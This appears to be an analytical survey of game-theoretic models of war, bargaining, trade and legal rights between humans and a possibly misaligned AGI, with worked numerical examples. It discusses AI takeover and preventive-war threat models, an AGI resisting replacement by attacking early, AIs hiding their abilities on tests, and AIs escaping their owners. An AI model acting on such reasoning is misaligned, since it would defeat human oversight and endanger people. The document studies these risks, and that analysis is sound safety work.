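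Goldstein suggests investing in better measurement of AI capabilities and in research on how AI systems work. This should prevent some wars caused by misjudgement. But Powell points out that learning more about an opponent can also make war more likely. In the 1930s, British leaders made concessions to Hitler while they were unsure how much he wanted, and became more willing to fight as they grew more certain that nothing acceptable would satisfy him. Accurate tests might similarly make humans more willing to fight an AGI by convincing them that it was about to overtake them.

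Hidden strength also doesn't make war certain. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a coin came up heads. On that view, uncertainty about an AGI's strength makes war more likely at any given moment of the contested period, but we can't use it to predict when, or whether, fighting will break out.

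### Deals that shifts in power undo

Now suppose that both sides know the odds, but the odds are about to change. Humans would win a war today with probability 0.7, but from the next period onwards that probability falls to 0.1. War today is still worth 6.5 to them. How much could peace be worth to them?

The AGI can give humans at most the whole prize this period, which is worth 1. After that, it will be much stronger. If it makes every offer, as the rising side does in Liu and Wen's (2021) *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?*, it will then give humans just enough to stop them fighting. War will be worth $0.1 \times 10 - 0.5 = 0.5$ to humans by then, so peace is worth at most $1 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 1.45$ to them today. Humans attack because war now is worth more to them than that.

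If humans' later chance of winning is 0.68 instead, war will be worth 6.3 to them in the next period, so peace can be worth up to $1 + 0.9 \times 6.3 = 6.67$ today. That is more than the 6.5 they would get from war now, so a bargain exists. The AGI only has to leave humans 0.83 of this period's prize to make them willing to wait.

The assumption that the AGI makes every offer is harsh. If humans were such good negotiators that they got everything the two sides save by not fighting, peace would be worth more:

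| Humans' later chance of winning | Most that peace is worth to them if the AGI makes every offer | Most it is worth if humans get all the savings from peace | War today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.45 | 2.35 | 6.5 |
| 0.60 | 5.95 | 6.85 | 6.5 |
| 0.68 | 6.67 | 7.57 | 6.5 |

Negotiating skill determines the outcome in the middle case, but it can't keep the peace in the top case. The AGI would like to promise humans a large share forever, and humans would like to believe it, but both know the AGI could break that promise as soon as it became strong.

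Powell found a general condition for this kind of failure. Let $M_A(t)$ and $M_H(t)$ be the values of war at time $t$ to the AGI and to humans, let $B$ be the value of the whole prize, and let $\delta$ be the discount factor. If the AGI is the rising side, bargaining breaks down when

$$\delta M_A(t+1) - M_A(t) > B - \left[M_A(t) + M_H(t)\right].$$

The left side measures how much the AGI's position improves in one period, and the right side is the loss that peace avoids. When humans' chance falls to 0.1, the left side is $0.9 \times 8.5 - 2.5 = 5.15$ and the right side is $10 - 9 = 1$. The condition is easier to meet when war would cause smaller losses, because the right side is then smaller.

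The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If humans' chance of winning falls from 0.7 to 0.1 in nine equal steps instead of one, peace becomes just barely possible. Under one schedule that works, humans take the entire prize for six periods and more than 80% of it for the next three, after which the AGI takes 85% forever. This schedule is worth about 6.55 to humans today, slightly more than attacking, and the AGI never gains by fighting while it waits. If the same fall took eight periods, no such schedule would work.

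Goldstein expects dangerous shifts in the balance of power. Research on scaling laws found that language models improve predictably as developers add data and computing power, which suggests continued growth. Some abilities have appeared abruptly during that growth, and AIs that improve AIs might speed it up further. Steady growth is the least worrying, since the nine-step example shows that bargaining can sometimes preserve peace during it. Abrupt jumps are worse, but a sudden gain on a benchmark, in arithmetic for example, does not necessarily make an AI much more likely to win a war.

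In the first row of the table, humans start the war, with a 70% chance of winning, because a rising AGI would rather wait. So a shift in power can make the contested period very short, and that period can still be most likely to end in a safe order, provided that humans see the shift coming while they can still win. If they notice too late, they no longer have good odds in a war.

Peace also does not guarantee that humans do well. If each side lost 6.5 in a war instead of 0.5, attacking would be worth only 0.5 to humans, and they would keep the peace even though the AGI would soon dominate them. Liu and Wen describe another way to keep the peace, in which the rising side keeps the prize small until the shift in power is over. They write about trade barriers between states, but an AGI could similarly hold back inventions that humans could not make without it. If the AGI keeps the prize at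 0.15 per period until it has grown strong, and a war would destroy the chance of ever raising the prize, then attacking is worth 0.55 to humans and waiting is worth 0.6. Humans therefore wait, and end up with about 5% of the full prize.

### Bargains about power itself

Some concessions change the balance of power. Goldstein gives two examples that are central to any deal with an AGI. The AGI becomes stronger if humans let it improve itself, even a little, and weaker if it accepts an off-switch. He compares these concessions to the 1967 dispute over the Golan Heights, where whoever held the high ground gained a military advantage.

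Baliga and Sjöström call one version of this Ethelred's trap, after the English king who paid Danish invaders to leave and found that they came back for more. For example, humans and an AGI might have a single contest over resources worth 1, in which each side loses 0.1 if they go to war and the AGI's chance of winning is 0.5 plus 0.4 times its share of the resources. An AGI with a tenth of the resources would win with probability 0.54, so it prefers war, worth 0.44, to the 0.1 it has. Giving it more resources also raises its chance of winning, so it would prefer war until it had two thirds. Humans would rather fight at the start than let it have more than 64%, so no division is acceptable to both sides.

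The two sides could escape the trap if humans gave the AGI resources a little at a time in exchange for peace. This works if the AGI can commit to peace for at least one period at a time and its power grows smoothly with its resources. It fails if the AGI's power jumps at some threshold, such as having enough computer chips to train a much better successor, because one of the transfers would have to take the AGI across it.

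War can break out even if the balance of power never shifts. Powell notes that a state may prefer war if deterring an enemy forever would cost more than trying to eliminate it. In the running example, war destroys 1 unit of value in total. A permanent truce would cost more than that if humans had to spend more than a tenth of the prize every period on watching the AGI.

### An AGI facing replacement

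The same reasoning applies to an AGI whose position is about to get worse. AI companies replace their models with newer ones, and a model is a declining power if its replacement has different goals or helps humans guard against it.

Suppose our AGI has a 30% chance of taking over today, but humans will retire it at the end of the period, after which it has no chance. Fighting is worth 2.5 to the AGI, and humans can give it at most 1 this period, so it fights. It would fight at any chance of success above 15%.

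Humans might promise to spend 0.2 of the prize on the AGI's goals in every period after its retirement. Together with this period's prize, that would be worth 2.8 to the AGI and leave humans with 7.2, so both would prefer this deal to war. But in this case humans are the side that can't commit, because a retired AGI can't punish them for breaking the promise.

This motive disappears if the successor has the same goals, since the AGI then loses nothing it cares about by being replaced. It is also weak if the AGI cares only about tasks that it will finish before it retires. Otherwise, rapid progress in AI could give both sides a reason to strike early, since humans would be losing ground to AIs in general and each AGI would be losing ground to its successor. The AGI's reason is more worrying for human survival, since it might attack with a 15% chance of success, which an AGI with time to wait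 would consider far too low.

### Fear of a first strike and wars without limits

If striking first gives a large enough advantage, even a side that would much prefer peace may attack because it fears the other is about to. Baliga and Sjöström show how this fear can spread when a few players would attack whatever the other side did. Nobody can tell who those players are, so the least reluctant of the peaceful players attack as a precaution. That makes attacks more likely, which frightens slightly more reluctant players into attacking, and so on. Under some conditions everyone attacks, even though the chance of meeting a player who would attack regardless was close to zero.

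An AGI and its overseers could easily have little time to find out whether an alarm is real, because humans might be able to cut its power within minutes, or it might be able to copy itself beyond their reach just as quickly. Goldstein notes that AIs may decide very quickly and force people to hurry, and that hurried people make more mistakes.

A war need not kill everyone, and states often hold back even while fighting. Goldstein treats this as a problem of coordination and gives it the following payoffs, with one side's listed first:

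| | The other side wages total war | The other side wages limited war |
|---|---|---|
| **Total war** | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| **Limited war** | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

Both sides do best if both hold back. But a side that holds back alone gets nothing, so with these numbers holding back makes sense only if the other side is at least 50% likely to do the same.

Enemies who can't talk to each other need an obvious limit at which to stop escalating. The economist Thomas Schelling called such limits focal points, and examples include a coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. Goldstein argues that most focal points work because they apply to both sides. A country spares its enemy's cities partly so that the enemy will spare its own. AIs may have no cities or civilians, and their data centres may be inside human cities, where attacking them would kill people. He therefore thinks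 a war between AIs and humans could move towards total war even if both sides wanted to limit it.

This is an important link between humans losing control of AGI and human extinction, but the argument for it rests on analogy, and AIs may have more to lose than it implies. Data centres, power stations and undersea cables are easy to spot, and an AGI would presumably want to keep some of them. Goldstein relies on this in one of his own proposals, in which humans publish a list matching each city to a computing cluster they would destroy if that city were attacked. He also suggests giving AIs their own territory, possibly Antarctica, so that any fighting would at least be over a border.

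Goldstein limits his analysis to AIs with roughly human-level power. He says that strategic models of war don't apply to humans who step on anthills, because the stronger side can win with almost no losses. His analysis therefore doesn't cover an AGI so strong that humans have nothing to bargain with.

### A formal model of confrontation

Saklakov draws a stronger conclusion from his January 2026 model of an AGI that chooses between cooperation and takeover. He calls the difference in value between the two policies the AGI's confrontation incentive:

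$$\Delta = V_{\text{takeover}} - V_{\text{cooperate}},$$

If $\Delta$ is positive, the AGI gains by fighting. The patient AGI, with a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown per step, would accept a loss of up to 48.7 to take over, so if the loss is only 40, $\Delta$ is 8.7.

He then adds humans as a second player, who can trust the AGI or try to shut it down first. He describes most of the payoffs only in words, with the humans' listed first:

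| | AGI cooperates | AGI fights |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans trust** | high, high | very low, $V_{\text{takeover}}$ |
| **Humans preempt** | moderate, 0 | low, low |

When $\Delta$ is negative, trust and cooperation form an equilibrium, because neither side gains by changing course alone. Saklakov claims that when $\Delta$ is zero or more, no stable peaceful equilibrium exists. Either humans move first because they foresee that the AGI may betray them, or the AGI moves first.

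The claim fails when $\Delta$ is exactly zero. The AGI then gets the same from fighting as from cooperating, and humans still do best by trusting a cooperative AGI, so mutual trust is an equilibrium. It is fragile, because the slightest change could make the AGI prefer fighting. The error is small, since $\Delta$ will almost never be exactly zero.

A more serious problem is that Saklakov's model treats the risk of shutdown as fixed, whatever humans decide. He describes trust as letting the AGI operate without intervening. If humans did that, the risk would be zero, and the AGI in his model would have no reason to fight. The real obstacle is that humans who trust the AGI now may later change their minds, and the AGI knows it. The theorem omits this difficulty, which is Fearon's commitment problem.

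The players also can't make deals. A positive $\Delta$ means the AGI prefers war to its present treatment, but humans could treat it better. In the example with $\Delta = 8.7$, they could make cooperation at least as good as war for the AGI by raising its reward by 18% or by cutting the risk of shutdown from 1% to 0.7% per step. Saklakov's result therefore shows that some existing arrangements are unstable, but it doesn't show that all possible arrangements are.

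Even without deals, open conflict does not always follow. Saklakov doesn't say how the AGI's payoff from fighting humans who have moved against it compares with the 0 it gets from being shut down. If fighting is worse, the AGI would rather submit once humans move against it. But if it is going to submit, humans would rather trust it, and if they trust it, it would rather fight. No pair of fixed choices is then an equilibrium, so the two sides would have to choose unpredictably, and the outcome would sometimes be peace or a quiet shutdown.

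Saklakov also assumes that each side knows the other's incentives, but argues in the same paper that working out an advanced AGI's incentives may be computationally intractable. If he is right, humans would have to guess. They might shut down an AGI that would never have attacked, or trust one that was about to, and we could not predict which mistake they would make from the sign of $\Delta$ alone.

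Finally, the model treats humanity as one player. Fearon made the same simplification for states, and admitted that leaders who benefit from a war without bearing its losses are probably an important cause of real wars. Powell describes wars that happen only because factions within a state can't commit to a division among themselves. Saklakov acknowledges that rival human groups might compete to control an AGI, but leaves the analysis to future work.

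His prediction that humans would strike first is weaker if humanity doesn't act as a single agent. Suppose that shutting down a risky AGI would cost its owner 10 units of profit, while leaving it running carries a 50% chance of a takeover in which humanity would lose 1,000 units, including 10 lost by the owner. Humanity as a whole should give up the 10 units of profit to avoid an expected loss of 500, but the owner's expected loss is only 5, so the owner keeps the AGI running. Other governments might want it shut down but be unable to reach it, or each might wait for another to take the risk.

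But division among governments also makes it harder for humans to promise peace. If ten governments each have a 0.1% chance of shutting the AGI down at any step, it faces a total risk of about 1%, as in the example above. A treaty with nine of them would reduce the risk to 0.1%. Cooperation would then be worth about 91 to the AGI, and a takeover would be worth 99 minus its losses from fighting, so it would still fight if it expected to lose less than 8. To remove the motive entirely, humans would need the tenth government to sign and would have to give the AGI some reason to believe that all ten would keep their word.

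## Trade, dependence and legal rights as grounds for lasting coexistence

Rivals can stay at peace without trusting each other's promises. If an AGI needs people to run its power stations, it loses by killing them. Hope for living alongside a misaligned AGI rests largely on finding arrangements like this, in which the AGI leaves humans alive because that serves its own goals.

### Peace between unequal species

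One version of the case starts from biology, where creatures of very unequal power often live side by side. Some of these relationships are *mutualisms*, in which both sides gain. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves wander close to their young, and the wolves leave the young alone even though they would be easy prey. Zoologists suspect that the wolves keep other predators away and that the monkeys make rodents easier for the wolves to find. Humans could probably wipe out bees, but we need them to pollinate crops.

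Other relationships depend on *avoiding conflict*. When jellyfish sting swimmers, the swimmers go somewhere else because that is easier than clearing the sea of jellyfish. Rival companies, and even rival gangs, often look for new customers instead of trying to destroy each other, since a cornered opponent fights hard. The most common pattern is *indifference*, as with plankton, which few people ever think about.

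On this view, greater intelligence doesn't make violence more likely, because an AGI clever enough to exterminate humans easily would also be clever enough to find uses for them, or to get its energy from places where humans aren't in the way.

The huge number of species we leave in peace shows that being able to destroy others does not always lead to doing so. But it is poor evidence about our own prospects, because most of those species live where we want nothing. Rainforest animals are a better comparison, and people have destroyed many of their habitats without bearing them any ill will. Humans occupy farmland, river valleys and the ground around power stations, which an AGI might well want. Looking only at species alive today also leaves out those that people have already exterminated.

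Mutualisms can end too. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, argues that very unequal partners stay together either because the stronger one still needs what the weaker one does, or because it controls the weaker one's reproduction, as people do with domesticated animals. The microbe *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria, which most complex cells depend on, after it acquired another way to do their essential work. The United States lost most of its horses and mules once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. A cheap mechanical pollinator would put bees in the same position.

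### Contract rights for AIs

Unlike bees, people can negotiate. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the legal scholar Salib and the philosopher Goldstein (2026) propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies already can. Their proposal is for AIs of very roughly human-level power, which might win a fight with humanity but couldn't count on winning.

Today an AI is its owner's property. If its goals overlap with the owner's by only 40%, the owner would do better to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%, and the police and courts would support the owner. The AI therefore has a reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein represent the situation with these payoffs, with the humans' listed first:

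| | AI attacks | AI ignores humans |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humans ignore AI** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does. If the other is peaceful, attacking yields 5,000 instead of 3,000, and if the other attacks, it yields 1,000 instead of 0. So both attack and end up with 1,000 each, although each would have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

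Salib and Goldstein think a legal right not to be switched off is an unreliable basis for coexistence, because humans lose whatever the right gives the AI. Suppose full control of an obedient AI is worth 5,000 to humans, and ignoring it is worth 3,000. Humans could give up 1,500 and keep 3,500, and the AI would get more than it gets by fighting. But if control is worth only 3,999, humans have to give up at least 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile for the AI, which leaves them with at most 2,999, less than they get by ignoring it. Humans would also be tempted to take the right back later.

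Humans and an AI could not rely on a contract not to fight, because no court would be left to enforce it if the AI overthrew humanity. Courts can enforce smaller contracts, though. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to spend on its own goals, and then make another such bargain. Property rights would let it keep what it earned, and the right to sue would protect it from people who would rather destroy its hardware than honor the deal.

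In the model, every trade is worth 3 to each side. A successful surprise attack is still worth 5,000, but it can happen only once, because it leaves nobody to trade with. After 1,667 trades, peace has paid more than an attack would have:

| | AI attacks | AI trades |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humans trade** | 0, 5,000 | more than 5,000 each |

Some evidence suggests that trade promotes peace among humans. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Hindus and Muslims have less conflict today in Indian cities where the two groups have a long history of trade. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But none of these groups was close to being able to do entirely without the other's work.

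### How much future trade is worth

Trade doesn't remove the danger of war, even in the model. A side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading, so mutual attack is still an equilibrium. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to each side, trading is the better choice only when the other side is at least 50% likely to trade too. If it is worth 10,000, 17% is enough. More valuable trade therefore reduces the trust that peace requires, and a well-known law might supply some of that trust by helping each side predict what the other will do.

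Salib and Goldstein leave out impatience and suggest that including it would generally only raise the number of trades required, but it could make any number of trades insufficient. If each side values the next trade at $d$ times the present one, endless trade is worth $3/(1-d)$, which exceeds 5,000 only if $d$ is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, an AI would have to value a reward a year away at more than 80% of the same reward today. A thousand trades a day would solve the problem, since they would be worth 3,000 a day.

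The prospect of trade ending has a similar effect. Suppose both sides knew that the AI would have no use for people after the 10,000th trade. Both would expect an attack at that point, so each would gain by attacking just before it, and the same reasoning applies back to the first trade. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their peaceful equilibrium needs a series of trades with no fixed end. An uncertain end is less destructive, but it still limits the value of trade. If every trade has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the last, each side can expect trade to be worth only about 3,000.

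A more basic difficulty is that the model lets the benefits of trade accumulate forever but fixes the value of victory at 5,000. A victorious AI could go on using captured land and power stations for centuries. It would therefore have to compare what people add to its output each year with what it gives up by coexisting with them.

### Wages, subsistence and theft

Economists have a well-known reason to expect that people would always contribute something. Salib and Goldstein illustrate it with Alice, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, takes an hour and charges $300. Alice is faster, but she hires Betty anyway, because half an hour of Alice's time is worth $500. Betty has a *comparative advantage*, meaning that she gives up less than Alice does to get the job done. Similarly, an AI whose only goal is to discover prime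 numbers might hire people to maintain its servers, even if it could do the work better itself.

Comparative advantage means that both sides can do better by trading than by not trading, but wages may still fall below the cost of staying alive, and theft may still be more profitable than trade.

Suppose an AI is short of energy, and one of its robots can repair a server rack using 2 units of it. A person needs a day to do the same repair, and 10 units a day for food and heating. The AI will pay at most 2 units for the job. Someone with another income would gain by doing it for 1.5, but nobody can live on that wage. If the AI could seize the land that provides the person's 10 units and have a robot do the repair, it would be 9.5 units a day better off than by trading, before counting the cost of the seizure.

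Salib and Goldstein accept this exception, writing that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to "let humans starve in the dark". They are more hopeful about an AI short of computer chips, because people don't need specialised chips to survive. If the robot's repair used chip time worth 50 units of energy to the AI, the AI would be willing to pay a person 15 units for the repair. Seizing the land would then leave the AI 25 units a day worse off, because it would lose the worker.

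However, an AI with plenty of energy and materials would presumably try to make more chips. Mohseni notes that the economics writer Noah Smith, whose argument Salib and Goldstein use, also concedes this. If an AI can turn energy into computing power, it may benefit from taking the energy people need, even if they starve. A shortage of chips could therefore protect humans for years but not permanently.

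### Compromise and deals while the AI is weak

Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, also favours legal rights for AIs. He expects some unaligned AIs to seek autonomy, either by escaping from their owners' computers or by openly campaigning for freedom. Researchers in "AI control" try to prevent such AIs from gaining independence. Barnett would instead let them pursue their goals openly within the law, which would give them less reason to deceive us.

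The case for compromise depends on the AI's power being limited. An AI that isn't stronger than everyone else combined risks losing everything if it tries to take over, and it may get most of what it wants legally. Suppose lawful work would eventually earn it 80% of the world's wealth, while a takeover attempt would leave it with either everything or nothing. If each extra percent is worth the same to it, it should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 80%. It might also support property rights to protect itself from newer AIs that could one day rob it. Humans could then live on what they own, as many retired people do.

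Whether the compromise lasts depends on how the AI's chance of success and its lawful share change. If its chance of success rises to 99% while its lawful share stays at 80%, it attacks. If its lawful share rises to 99.9%, it has little to gain by attacking, and humans live on the remaining 0.1% of what may be a far larger economy.

Humans could also make narrower deals that don't have to settle who will own the world, such as offering computing time to any AI that admits its goals differ from the ones its makers intended and helps them prove it. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 1,000, has a 2% chance of achieving one if it stays silent, and otherwise expects its owners to replace it. Staying silent has an expected value of 20 to the AI, so a reward worth 30 should persuade it to confess. If its chance of success were 30%, the reward would have to be worth more than 300. Such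 deals therefore need the smallest rewards while the AI is still weak, which is also when a warning is most useful.

The AI would have to believe humans would pay after learning its secret and switching it off. Contract and property rights might help if an independent trust held the payment and could sue on the AI's behalf, although a later government could change the law. Humans would also have to check the confession, because any AI that wanted computing time would have a reason to invent one.

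### When the AI needs people and when it doesn't

Mohseni's paper is useful here because it compares a peaceful bargain with the world before AI, whereas most earlier models compared peace with war. In his model, humans and an AI population divide one unit of resources. The outcome depends on five quantities:

- *Capability* ($\kappa$) is how much the AI achieves with each unit of resources.
- *Independence* ($\theta$) is the fraction of that productivity that the AI would keep without human labour and institutions. It is 0 if the AI depends on people completely and 1 if it doesn't need them at all.
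- *Bargaining power* runs from 0 to 1 and reflects advantages such as patience and speed.
- *Cost of conflict* is what each side loses if bargaining fails.
- *Care* ($\alpha$) is the weight that the AI gives to human welfare instead of its own goal, from 0 to 1.

Human welfare from a share $x$ of resources is $1-e^{-sx}$, where $s$ is how productive those resources are when humans control them. Before AI, humans had everything and $s$ was 1, so their welfare was about 0.63. If AI raises $s$ to 3, a third of the resources would make humans as well off as before.

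Mohseni calls the relationship mutualistic if both sides are better off than they would be without each other. His first theorem concerns an AI that doesn't care about people at all. A division that benefits both sides exists if and only if

$$\theta < 1-\max(x_h,\bar{x}),$$

where $x_h$ is the share that makes humans as well off as before AI, and $\bar{x}$ is the share that keeps human workers and institutions going. Capability drops out because it multiplies what the AI can achieve with human help and without it by the same amount.

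First, take an AI that needs human labour. It would keep only 20% of its productivity without people, so it gains from any agreement that gives them at least the 5% they need to keep working and less than 80% of the resources. Suppose that failed bargaining would cost humans half of their former welfare and the AI nothing beyond the loss of human help. Mohseni's formulas then give these agreements:

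| AI's bargaining power | Humans' share of resources | Human welfare (0.63 before AI) | AI's output as a share of its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39% | 0.69 | 61% |
| 0.85 | 22% | 0.48 | 78% |
| Close to 1 | 13% | 0.32 | 87% |

Nobody fights in any of these cases, and the AI does much better than the 20% it could manage alone. But only the first agreement is mutualistic. In the others, humans accept a worse life than they had before AI because refusing would leave them as badly off or worse. This is Mohseni's second theorem: bargaining guarantees people only what they would get if it failed, and an AI with enough bargaining power can give them no more than that, unless it has to give more to keep them working.

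"Unstable" in the paper's title therefore means that a relationship can stop being good for humans as AI advances. Mohseni doesn't show that it must end in war or extinction. The agreement in the bottom row could last for centuries if the AI kept needing workers, and humans would be disempowered throughout.

Now suppose that robots can do everything people did, so that $\theta = 1$. Every unit of resources the AI leaves to humans reduces its output, and it gets nothing in return. If it doesn't care about people and they can't hurt it, it would accept no bargain. Without a bargain, humans keep half of their former welfare if conflict is as destructive as before, none of it if they would lose everything in a conflict, and all of it if the AI wants nothing they have.

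Humans who are no longer useful to the AI can still secure a share of resources for a time by threatening damage. If they could destroy 40% of the AI's output, it would rather let them have up to 40% of the resources than fight, and they need only a third. But if the AI became ten times as capable and humans could still do only the same amount of damage, they could destroy just 4% of its output. A 4% share would give humans a welfare of 0.11, less than the 0.32 they would expect from refusing, so there would be no agreement.

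Care is the remaining possibility. For a fully independent AI that loses nothing from conflict, Mohseni's third theorem requires at least

$$\alpha \geq \frac{\kappa x_h}{\kappa x_h+b_H},$$

where $b_H$ is human welfare before AI. In this example, the minimum is 0.35 when $\kappa=1$ and 0.98 when $\kappa=100$. The exact numbers depend on the units in which we measure human welfare and the AI's goal. The upward trend depends on the assumption that extra resources become ever more valuable to the AI compared with what they are worth to humans. Mohseni tested the model with thousands of combinations of values. Where independence, bargaining power and the human cost of conflict were all high, the median requirement was 0.98 under this assumption, and 0.51 if the value of the AI's goal didn't grow with its capability.

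Barnett has argued that an AI with no need for humans would also have less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees that an AI with limited wants could satisfy humans who care only about consumption using few resources. He adds that people may want to be able to correct the AI, and that it could have a reason to resist correction even if its wants were limited.

### What happens as the AI grows stronger

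An AI might need people at first and later stop needing them. In Mohseni's fifth theorem, which covers this change, humans and the AI make an initial agreement. Humans can then halt further development and keep that agreement, or let the AI grow and negotiate again. They halt if they expect the later agreement to be worse for them.

Halting the AI's development may leave both sides worse off. In the first row of the table, humans have a welfare of 0.69 and the AI achieves 0.61 when its capability is 1. If its capability rose to 10 and it gave humans half of the resources, human welfare would be 0.78 and the AI would achieve 5. But once the AI no longer needed people, it would prefer to give them nothing, so humans who foresaw this would halt its development. A binding promise made in advance would solve this commitment problem.

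Making the AI care somewhat more about people doesn't necessarily help. In one of Mohseni's examples, wasteful halts occur in 65% of later situations if the AI doesn't care about humans, in 86% if its level of care, $\alpha$, is 0.8, and in none if $\alpha$ is at least 0.998. These percentages are shares of a grid of possible situations, not probabilities. A moderately caring AI offers a better first agreement, so humans have more to lose by letting it grow.

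Humans also have to know when to halt an AI. If they would stop any highly capable AI, even one that cares about them has a reason to underperform on tests, provided that it wants to continue and hiding its ability has small enough drawbacks. Mohseni finds that, under these conditions and if highly capable AIs aren't too common, both caring and uncaring AIs hide their ability, so catching an AI hiding its ability wouldn't reveal its goals. He therefore advises against basing the decision to halt an AI on capability alone.

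### What would make coexistence last

Trade will keep the peace only while the AI expects to lose more by ending trade than it would gain by taking what people own. For this to last, people must keep supplying something the AI can't make or replace. New kinds of human work might keep appearing, and richer technology would reduce the share of resources people need. If AI made resources ten times as productive in human hands, a tenth of them would restore the old standard of living, and mutualism would be possible up to an AI independence from people of 0.9, on a scale where 1 is complete independence. At complete independence, mutualism would fail however productive resources became.

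People must also avoid undercutting each other. Mohseni's eighth theorem shows that if the AI can buy what it needs from several identical groups of humans, each group gets no more than it would without an agreement. This complicates Salib and Goldstein's proposal, because letting AIs trade freely with anyone might make peace more attractive to them but also lower human wages. A coalition that controlled chip production could bargain harder, but the benefits would go to its members, and everyone else would depend on their generosity.

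For deterrence to sustain coexistence, the damage that humans can inflict must grow with the AI's output. Salib and Goldstein mention a possible "dead hand" system that would automatically destroy resources valuable to AIs after a takeover. This might deter an AI that needed those resources, but it would stop working if the AI could disable the system or replace the resources elsewhere. The system could also cause a disaster by accident.

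The other routes to coexistence depend more on the AI itself. An AI with limited wants, or one that has no use for anything humans need, could leave us alone indefinitely. One that cared enough about people could treat us better, but its care would have to survive copying and modification. Suppose that caring AIs leave a third of their resources to humans and uncaring ones leave nothing. If overseers catch half of the uncaring AIs and confiscate half of the resources of each one they catch, an uncaring AI loses a quarter of its resources on average, which is less than the third a caring AI gives up. By Mohseni's seventh theorem, uncaring AIs then spread if AIs multiply in proportion to the resources they keep.

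Humans would have to secure any binding promise from an AI while they could still refuse to let it grow, and the promise would have to hold even if the AI might later outwit its enforcers. Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs rights to improve themselves, copy themselves without oversight or keep their abilities private, partly because sudden gains in power could upset the balance. Enforcing those limits would slow an AI's progress towards no longer needing people. If it still reached that point, wanted what humans had and didn't care about them, trade would only have delayed the conflict. The delay could still save lives if people used it to learn how to check an AI's goals or make its promises binding.

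## Worlds with many competing AIs

If an AGI no longer needed people and had no rivals, people might not be strong enough to stop it from taking what they own. A second AGI might step in, if only to keep the first from growing too powerful. But two AGIs might also harm people while fighting over the planet, or divide it peacefully and leave nothing for us.

### How far ahead one AI could get

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts in which the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in late 2008. Hanson expected many projects to advance more or less together, while Yudkowsky expected one AI to leave the rest behind.

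Hanson's favourite example was Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, which would help them build even better ones. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. If tools that improve tools let a small group get far ahead of everyone else, Engelbart's group had an excellent chance to do it. Instead, it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson thought that good tools need thousands of small insights, which accumulate only in a large community of builders and users.

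He also listed factors that widen or narrow the gap between the best competitor and the others. The gap widens if early wins make later ones easier, or if quality depends on a few crucial design choices. It narrows if competitors can copy each other, share standards and buy each other's products. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth. Farming and industry spread much more evenly, which he attributed mainly to information leaking more easily. If AI is like industry, many AIs will have similar abilities, and each will depend on suppliers, so ruining them would harm it too.

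Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools fed back into their own improvement far too slowly. He thought AI progress contains cliffs, where one discovery lets its owner take over the world even if everybody had shared their work until then. An unFriendly AI in that position might get 10 units of value from trading and 1,000 from taking over, so it would take over. Hanson answered that people can cause a total war over any big technology by expecting one, and that Yudkowsky needed to give an argument that AI was different.

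In Yudkowsky's payoffs, a takeover is sure to succeed. If failure leaves the attacker with nothing, his AI needs only a 1% chance of success to make an attack worthwhile, but ten AIs that could share the same 1,000 units equally would each need a 10% chance. Having several rival AIs therefore makes peace more likely if they can defend themselves and each has a large share to lose.

What Hanson found hardest to believe was the speed. He doubted that an AI could double its abilities in something like an hour, long before other teams could react. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, put the comparison between lead and reaction time into a formula. Let $L$ be the leading AGI's head start over the next one, $A$ the time it needs to prepare a decisive attack, and $D$ the time the next one needs to prepare a defence. The leader ends up alone if

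$$A < L + D.$$

Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare, a defence takes 3, and the lead is 15 days. The follower is ready on day 18, before the attack comes, so both survive. With a 60-day lead and an attack that takes 6 days, the leader wins long before the follower can act. The time each AGI takes to become dangerous doesn't affect the outcome if it is the same for both, so gradual progress doesn't keep AIs in balance by itself. Even if AGI took thirty years to develop, a two-month lead at the end could be decisive.

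Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suspect that attackers will often have the advantage, at least when neither side has spent much on security. If a system has 100 flaws and each side finds one at random, the attacker has a 99% chance of finding one the defender hasn't fixed. A defender who spends enough to find all 100 is safe. Their model also assumes that the leader wants to attack as soon as it can, and leaves out the possibility that humans detect it and switch it off.

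### Whether numbers help

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer a world with many superintelligences to a world with one. They imagine that each new superintelligence has a 10% chance of sharing human values. A single one would then give humanity a 10% chance of a friendly ruler, whereas about a tenth of a large population would be on our side. People might also gain influence by joining coalitions, as small countries do.

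How much this helps depends on how many friendly AIs we need and on whether AIs go wrong independently:

| Situation | Chance that enough AIs are friendly |
|---|---|
| One AI | 10% |
| Ten independent AIs, and one friendly AI is enough | 65% |
| Ten independent AIs, and at least five must be friendly | 0.2% |
| Ten AIs that all share the same values | 10% |

A single friendly AI might be enough if it could shelter people on its own territory, or if the others would rather leave us alone than quarrel with it. It would not be enough if the other nine could outvote and disarm it. It is also doubtful that whether one AI turns out friendly would be independent of whether the others do, because companies copy each other's training methods and might copy each other's mistakes.

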